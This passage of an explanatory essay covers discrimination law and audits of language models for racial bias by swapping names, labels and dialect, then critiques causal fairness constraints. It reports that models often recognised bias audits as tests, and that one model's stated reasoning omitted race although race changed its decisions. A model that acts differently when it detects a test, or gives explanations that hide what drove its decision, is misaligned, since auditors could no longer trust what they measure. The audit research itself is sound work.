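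The law on credit is less settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has narrowed or eliminated three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a wider legal battle over the rule.

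Many states have their own disparate-impact laws, as Potomac Law notes, and Jung and colleagues describe those of California and Illinois as broader than federal law. State laws may face a challenge too, since the order requires the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides them, as the National Association of Realtors notes.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

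The European Union's closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This exception separates justified from unjustified differences, as a list of allowable factors would.

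Because the means must be necessary, a defendant in Europe also has to justify choosing the rule over less harmful ways of achieving the same aim. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to propose a less harmful alternative. A claimant in Europe can use statistics but does not always need them. This matters because several member states collect little data on race, and an auditor there may be unable to calculate even the raw gap.

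## Testing language models by changing names, race labels and dialect

In a correspondence audit, researchers send a decision-maker similar applications that signal different races, usually through the applicant's name, and compare the responses. Because the researchers can write the applications themselves, they don't need to adjust for differences between them. Social scientists have used this method to study hiring and housing for at least fifty years. Researchers now use it on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written requests.

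### Two experiments on employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each employer usually received two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. The résumés with Black names were therefore as good, on average, as those with white names.

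Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of applicants overall, and the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names, which implies rates of about 23% and 25%. The researchers applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, so they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

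An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Résumé experiments therefore compare averages over many applications, and can't show what an employer would have done with one particular résumé under another name.

### Observing both answers

Earlier requests don't affect a language model's response unless someone includes them in the new request. An auditor can therefore send the model the same file twice, with a different race each time, and observe both Y(b) and Y(w), which is impossible with a prosecutor.

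However, models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can get different answers. Suppose the charging office uses a model, and an auditor submits one file 100 times with the arrestee labeled Black and 100 times with the arrestee labeled white. The model recommends a charge 62 times with the Black label and 57 times with the white label. That 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 10,000 runs of each version, the margin would fall to about 1.4 points.

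Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this noise by repeating identical requests. One small model, ministral-3, gave different answers about recommending a strong opioid in 17% of the pairs of identical requests they compared. If its answers had differed equally often when the patient's race was changed, that alone would not have shown that race affected them.

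By repeating the test enough times, an auditor can observe how a signal affects the model's output for a given file. But the auditor has changed only words, and must still decide whether those words stand for race and what else they convey.

### Names

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced details that might contradict the new identity, such as the applicant's college.

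Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated each version from 1 to 5. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and again with the job moved to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

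Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on hiring for entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Release | Gap in favour of white names | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes |
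|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 points | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 points | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as the employers that Kline and colleagues tested. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names (two of them only weakly) and four showed no clear gap.

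Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from developers' efforts to train models to behave well. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single old model, GPT-3.5, which rated Black applicants higher than white ones in the Texas study. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different versions of the model, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general claim about how GPT-3.5 treats Black applicants.

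GPT-5.4-mini had almost no gap, but the last two columns show that its decision differed between the two names in 1,775 pairs (7%), more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap was small because differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Some of them may be noise, because the researchers used each version only once, and the setting they chose to minimise randomness doesn't always remove it. If the names did cause the differences, an applicant who lost an interview that way would have a complaint even though the average gap was close to zero.

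Names can also suggest social class or foreignness. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. They acknowledge that many Black Americans don't have distinctive names, so their results don't represent the average Black applicant.

A single name can distort a result too. In one part of their study, Young and Matthews found that Google's gemma3 model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two white male names. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. Using more names reduces this problem, but it can't separate race from class if most of the Black names on the list suggest a lower class.

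### Race labels

A label such as "a 38-year-old Black woman" makes race explicit. It is natural in a medical note but odd in a job application, and it may prompt a model to answer more carefully.

In their larger study, Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain. For 14 of the models, these included 50 cases written by a clinician. They stated race and sex in one condition and used names in another. None of their 1,386 comparisons with white men showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

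They did find six differences when they corrected only for the comparisons within each model, all with explicit labels and all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when set to reason before answering, offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men with the same symptoms. Their opioid results are less precise than their pain-rating results and are compatible with differences of up to about 16 points. The choice of model mattered far more. The share of responses recommending the high dose for a white man ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

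The effect of a label can also depend on the rest of the request. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested labelled candidates with differently worded job advertisements. Inclusive wording gave non-white candidates an advantage, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. An auditor who averaged over both kinds of advertisement could find no gap.

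### Dialect

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models respond to African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the request stated race, but made negative judgments when only dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

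*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a name test and a dialect test on the same 19 models. In the name test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies, in which only the name changed. In the dialect test, they judged 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both African American Vernacular English and Standard American English with the same content.

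All 19 models classified people with Black names as hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But all 19 classified the writers of the African American English versions as hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

The results also depend on the question asked. The models described people with Black names as self-disciplined 6 points less often, although they rated the same people as more hireable. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias auditors look for most often and left other stereotypes in place.

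The test estimates the effect of expressing the same content in one dialect instead of another. The 30.5 points are not the average effect of being Black, because many Black Americans don't use this dialect in job applications. Some of the penalty might apply to any English that readers consider informal or low in status. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, examined this possibility in housing-related judgments by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They concluded that the bias has two dimensions, racial identity and prestige.

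*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) warns against treating the dialect penalty as a matter of language alone, since people often judge Black speech through assumptions about the speaker's competence and status. An employer's reason for penalising a dialect also matters little to a qualified applicant who is turned down for a job that doesn't depend on dialect.

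### Four signals on the same requests

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared ways of signalling a user's race more systematically. They asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice in cases where race should not affect the answer, and signalled race with a first name, a label, dialect or an earlier conversation.

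In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. An auditor using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time.

One reason is that models often don't infer race from a name or dialect. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from labels, about 10% from dialect, and 9 to 36% from first names, depending on the list of names. In the Texas study, by contrast, most models named the intended race more than 90% of the time, perhaps because that study used full names.

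Dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't recognise the user's race. Of the three models, OLMo-2 had the largest gaps between dialects, yet it never identified a user writing in African American English as Black. Changing the dialect also changes how hard the text is to read, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

| Signal | What the test estimates | What else may change |
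|---|---|---|
| Name | The effect of a distinctive name on an otherwise identical file | Apparent class or foreignness, and associations with that particular name |
| Label | The effect of stating the person's race | How carefully the model answers |
| Dialect | The effect of expressing the same content in another dialect | Formality, reading level and prestige |

Name and label tests usually hold the rest of the file fixed, so they estimate an all-else-equal effect of the signal, not a within-race effect. Such tests can leave out the people a debate is about. Leavitt cites an experiment on French employers that varied applicants' religion but kept their Senegalese origin the same. It isolated the effect of religion, but public debate in France is mostly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa.

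### Realistic requests and recognisable tests

Most of these audits use short, artificial requests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that models show little bias in such tests when the request includes a warning against discrimination. They then kept the warnings and added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page.

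GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had interview rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for white candidates when given details about Meta. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all models and settings, the gaps consistently favoured Black candidates and reached 12 points. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

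The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor therefore needs to change the file and compare the decisions rather than rely on the model's explanations.

Karvonen and Marks also removed names and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can suggest prestige as well as race, so the researchers changed the models' internal activity. They used separate examples to find a pattern in it that differed for Black and white people, then set that pattern to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse candidates, which suggests that the models were using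 the college partly as a sign of race.

A more recent audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found much less racial disparity. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black and white applicants at rates within about half a percentage point of each other. Appearing first in a list of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race the audit measured.

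Models can also identify these tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications with different names, the result was a tie every time. When asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are little evidence of how the models treat race.

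The researchers therefore disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications. The models then identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no racial difference. The evidence is strongest for hiring. For lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

This is good evidence that current models don't penalise Black names much in simple hiring tasks, and several audits found a small advantage for those names. It is weaker evidence about real hiring systems, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal requests, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps only when they added realistic details. It also doesn't cover dialect, where the measured penalties are much larger.

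### What an audit leaves out

Changing one signal doesn't measure the effect of other differences between real files. For example, the charging algorithm that ignores race would pass the name and label tests but still have its 9-point gap.

Gaebler and colleagues examined the original Texas applications as well as the altered versions. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants, but gave one of the top two ratings to a larger share of white applicants. The direction of the gap therefore depended on where an employer set the cutoff, though the sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex changed the selection ratios very little.

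After those signs were removed, a statistical model could still predict race quite accurately from the rest of the application. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a similar problem with 620 résumés that all listed the same languages. Even without names, the remaining text revealed the applicant's sociocultural background about 76% of the time.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish each group's selection rate as a ratio to the highest group's rate. These ratios reflect differences between real applications, but they can't show whether the tool responds to race. An auditor with access to the tool can measure the gap on real applications, then change the names in them to test whether the tool responds to race.

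Neither test includes people who never reach the model. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work, and that many people hear about jobs through friends and relatives. A company that recruits mainly through its current staff could use a model that ignores race and still receive very few Black applicants. Similarly, an audit of the charging office's model would miss any discrimination in whom the police arrested, because the arrests happen before there is a file to change.

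## What happens when a definition becomes a constraint on the algorithm

A prosecutor's office that finds a 5-point direct effect of race could retrain its prosecutors, change what they read, or adopt an algorithm and require the direct effect to be zero. The last option turns a measurement into a constraint, a condition the designer must meet before pursuing any other goal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that constraints based on popular fairness definitions can harm the people they are supposed to protect. They cite a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have imposed such a constraint by requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

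### A college that values graduation and diversity

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what a decision-maker would give up by satisfying a causal definition from either family, whether it limits the effect of race on decisions or compares people with the same potential outcomes.

Their main example is a simulated college with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belong to a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared an applicant is, and both affect the applicant's test score. The college sees only race and the test score, x, and values admitting an applicant at

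u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, 0 if not).

The weight the college gives to diversity, λ, is 1/4 in the simulation, so a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating ranks equally with an applicant outside the group who has a 75% chance.

For each definition, Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated which policy that satisfied it had the highest total value. In every case, some other policy would have admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. The result was the same lottery when they prohibited only the path from race through opportunities to the test score.

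Their equations imply roughly these results for the lottery and two alternatives:

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Admitted students who would graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 31,000 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,500 |
| The same, with 1,000 places moved to the target group | 17,700 | 38,300 |

Anyone who cares only about graduation and diversity would prefer the last policy to the lottery, however they weigh the two.

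### What "almost always" means

One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if everyone in a specified set of people strictly prefers the first. In the admissions example, the set contains everyone whose λ is zero or more. The general theorem allows other preferences, but the people in the set must agree on whether each applicant is worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. They can disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.

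Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, given such preferences, for almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) is strongly dominated by another policy.

The argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. An efficient policy must have a cutoff for each group, because everyone would approve of replacing an admitted applicant with a rejected, higher-ranked one from the same group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one group's cutoff determines the other's. The college can choose that cutoff to meet one of the two conditions, but the other will then hold only by coincidence.

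"Almost every" refers to how rare these coincidences are. Suppose that scores can only be low, medium or high. The three shares add up to 100%, so we can represent each possible population as a point in a triangle. If the exceptions form a thin line across the triangle, a population chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. (Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation of this idea for scores that can take any value.)

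So the phrase covers small harms as well as large ones. The theorem would still hold if a constraint left the college with one fewer graduate and one fewer target-group student out of 50,000. It also concerns exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their criticism extends to approximate constraints, but an efficient policy with a 3-point gap would satisfy a rule that allows a 5-point gap. The theorem also assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously. Exceptions can be more common when many people have exactly the same value, as they might in a charging office that sees only whether someone has a record.

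Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding. In this example, it requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient policy can in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

### When only a lottery qualifies

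In the charging office, counterfactual fairness can lead to a lottery. Suppose each arrestee must have the same chance of being charged as they would have had as a member of the other race. Suppose also that records depend on the single hidden scale described earlier, where Black people have a record if they are above 40 and white people if they are above 70.

1. A white arrestee with a record would also have one if Black. White and Black arrestees with records must therefore have the same chance of a charge.
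2. A Black arrestee with a record would have a 50% chance of one if white. Their chance of a charge must therefore be halfway between the chances for white arrestees with and without a record. It already equals the chance for white arrestees with a record, so all three must be equal.
3. A Black arrestee without a record would not have one if white either, so they must have the same chance as everyone else.

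If half of the arrestees are Black and the office charges as many people as it does now, it must charge 46% of them at random, regardless of their records.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their admissions example, changing an applicant's race could turn any test score into any other, so the college must ignore the scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could use age to select students, but still not test scores or race.

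The lottery result doesn't apply if being in the target group lowers everyone's score by the same amount. If that amount were 10 points, the college could satisfy the definition with cutoffs 10 points apart. One of the law school predictors that Kusner and colleagues built relies on such a constant shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, which seems right for something as complicated as the effect of race on education. The lottery result also doesn't apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare broader groups instead of people with identical recorded facts, though the broader theorem usually does apply to them.

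### Predicting first and weighing consequences afterwards

The alternative is to estimate each decision's consequences as accurately as possible, then choose the policy with the best overall outcome. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies this to bail. Let r be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the benefit of preventing that crime and c the cost of detaining someone. Detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, so the judge should detain people whose risk is at least c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cutoff is 50%.

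When the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the cutoff is too. Error rates will still usually differ between groups because of inframarginality, the problem Grossman and colleagues raised about bail, but Corbett-Davies and Goel don't regard this as unfair. They accept that different cutoffs could be justified if detention does more damage in one community than in another.

Accurate risk estimates may require information about group membership. Among people who scored 7 in the COMPAS data from Broward County, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who used the same cutoff for both sexes could therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk.

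Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses a prediction but not the prediction itself. A college that values diversity should estimate applicants' chances of graduating in the same way as a college that doesn't. The college that values diversity can then set a lower cutoff for the target group, as λ does in the admissions model. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* for a planner who builds an algorithm to benefit society. When a private organisation that may discriminate builds the algorithm, they recommend mandatory disclosure but no other restrictions on training.

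The policies that beat the lottery in the table use a separate cutoff for each group. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though they may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. So an American college may not be legally able to use a policy that everyone in the model prefers.

It also works better when people agree on how to value the consequences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast college admissions with screening for diabetes. Testing one person for diabetes doesn't prevent another from being tested, and most people would agree on which patients benefit. A college has limited places and has to decide whose priorities to follow.

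Even an agreed cutoff can be unfair if the risk estimates are poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the estimates are calibrated, but the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas. Unequal policing can also distort estimates based on arrests. Predicting only arrests for violent crime may reduce this problem, but some bias could remain.

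### Testing for different cutoffs

Cutoffs also provide an alternative way to measure discrimination. The economist Gary Becker treated discrimination as a double standard, as when a bank lends to Black applicants only if they are exceptionally likely to repay. To detect this, an outcome test compares how often decisions succeed for each group. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have set them a higher standard.

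But success rates describe everyone above the cutoff, not just the people close to it, so comparing them runs into the problem of inframarginality again. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example of a bank that lends to every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because more applicants in the first group are far above the cutoff. An outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank discriminated against the first group.

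Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) addressed inframarginality in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* with a threshold test, which estimates each group's cutoff and distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice. However, Gaebler and Goel point out that the test's results depend on the exact statistical model the analyst chooses, and that the data alone can't determine the cutoffs.

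One test for discrimination uses only two numbers for each group, the decision rate and the success rate. It finds discrimination against Black applicants if the bank lends to a smaller share of them than of other applicants, and those who get loans repay more often than other borrowers. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

To see why the combination is more reliable, suppose the bank does not set a higher cutoff for Black applicants. If they are generally more likely to repay than white applicants, at least as large a share of them will get loans. If they are generally less likely to repay, those who get loans will repay no more often than white borrowers. In both cases, one of the two signs of discrimination is missing.

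This argument needs an assumption about what "generally more likely" means. Among applicants with the same chance of repayment, the share who are Black must either never fall or never rise as that chance increases. The assumption can fail when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank uses a 50% cutoff for everyone. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay, while it lends to 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The test wrongly finds discrimination against the second group.

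Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on online loans, law students' bar exams, COMPAS scores and police searches. It held approximately in all four. They also simulated decisions with many different pairs of cutoffs, and when the test found discrimination, it almost always identified the right group. These checks use estimated risks, so they can't show how well the assumption holds for risks based on everything a real official knows.

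They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The signs of discrimination here are that a group is searched more often and that searches of its members find contraband less often. The test found discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. An outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people, which is hard to believe given other research on police searches.

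The finding is strong evidence that many agencies searched Black and Hispanic people at lower risk than white people. It doesn't show how much lower, or that individual officers treated people differently because of race. If officers in some districts search everyone more readily, and more Black people are stopped there, an agency could fail the test even if each officer uses the same cutoff for everyone. The test also covers only what happens after a stop, so it can't detect discrimination in whom officers stopped.

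### What removing each path costs

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim accept that fairness reduces accuracy, but measure the loss separately for each causal path. They compare how much removing a path reduces the racial gap with how much it increases prediction error.

Suppose half of the arrestees are Black and the charging office wants a score that predicts its prosecutors' decisions. The score can only add fixed amounts for race and for a record. The error in this table is the average squared difference between the score and the decision, coded as 1 for a charge and 0 for no charge.

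| Paths removed from the score | Racial gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 0.2233 |
| Direct path | 9 points | 0.2239 |
| Path through the record | 5 points | 0.2455 |
| Both | 0 points | 0.2484 |

Removing the direct path increases the error by 0.0006 if the office does it first, and by 0.0029 if it has already removed the path through the record. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders of removal. By that method, removing the direct path closes about seven times as much of the gap per unit of accuracy lost as removing the path through the record.

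They found a similar pattern when they predicted salaries from 2018 US census data, with sex as the protected trait. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men and women the most relative to the accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

This is consistent with the Pareto theorem and adds an estimate of how large the loss is and which requirement causes it. A designer could use that estimate to drop a constraint that causes a large loss and keep one that causes little.

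The weakness of this method is that lower accuracy doesn't always harm anyone. Removing the direct path lowers the accuracy of the office's score by 0.0006 because the score no longer reproduces its prosecutors' response to race, and nobody should regret that. Past salaries may also reflect discrimination. The method measures a real loss only when the outcome is worth predicting, such as whether a patient is ill.

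### Does the theorem assume too much?

A defender of causal constraints can object that the theorem assumes values that need to be justified. Everyone in the admissions model cares about graduation and diversity, and nobody cares whether the college penalizes applicants for opportunities they lost. Someone who thinks such penalties are wrong in themselves might accept fewer graduates to avoid them, and would not agree that the alternative policy is better.

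The model also assumes that the college counts all admitted students who graduate, even those who would have graduated elsewhere. In the simulation's equations, admission raises the chance of graduating from 44% to 56% for one moderately prepared applicant, but only from 92% to 95% for a very well prepared one. A college that wanted to increase the total number of graduates would prefer the first applicant, while one that wanted the highest graduation rate would prefer the second. These colleges rank applicants from the same group differently, so the theorem doesn't cover a set of decision-makers that includes both colleges.

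The objection refutes the claim that causal constraints are worse for everyone. But people who support a constraint because they expect it to help a disadvantaged group get into college and graduate should still want to know that another policy would do both better. The objection is also a poor defence of the lottery in the charging office, because few people who object to the effects of unequal policing would want prosecutors to choose whom to charge at random.

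### A sound diagnosis can be a poor design rule

The most successful reply is that the theorem is about policies that must satisfy a definition, not about using the definition to measure disparity. The charging office can learn from a total effect of 14 points without requiring its decisions to reduce that effect to zero.

Measuring a disparity can also point to a remedy outside the algorithm. If 6 of the 14 points come from heavier policing, the city can change its patrols. A charging lottery would remove the same 6 points from the charging gap, but police would keep giving Black residents more records, which employers and landlords could still use against them. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* takes a similar view. It favours judging algorithms by their effects on people's welfare, but still treats bias as a mechanism to study and a possible place to intervene.

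Nilforoshan and colleagues could accept most of this reply, since they criticise the definitions as principles for designing policies and think that weighing consequences itself requires causal reasoning. But the reply doesn't help if the office has the wrong causal graph, because its diagnosis will then be wrong even if it never imposes a constraint.

Some constraints can still be justified. Weighing consequences gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides how much each one counts, and a lender or a police department may have reasons to decide badly. An outsider can check a simple rule more easily than a long calculation, which favours rules an auditor can test directly, such as a ban on using race as an input, over counterfactual fairness. That ban also has drawbacks, as Kleinberg and colleagues found with college admissions.
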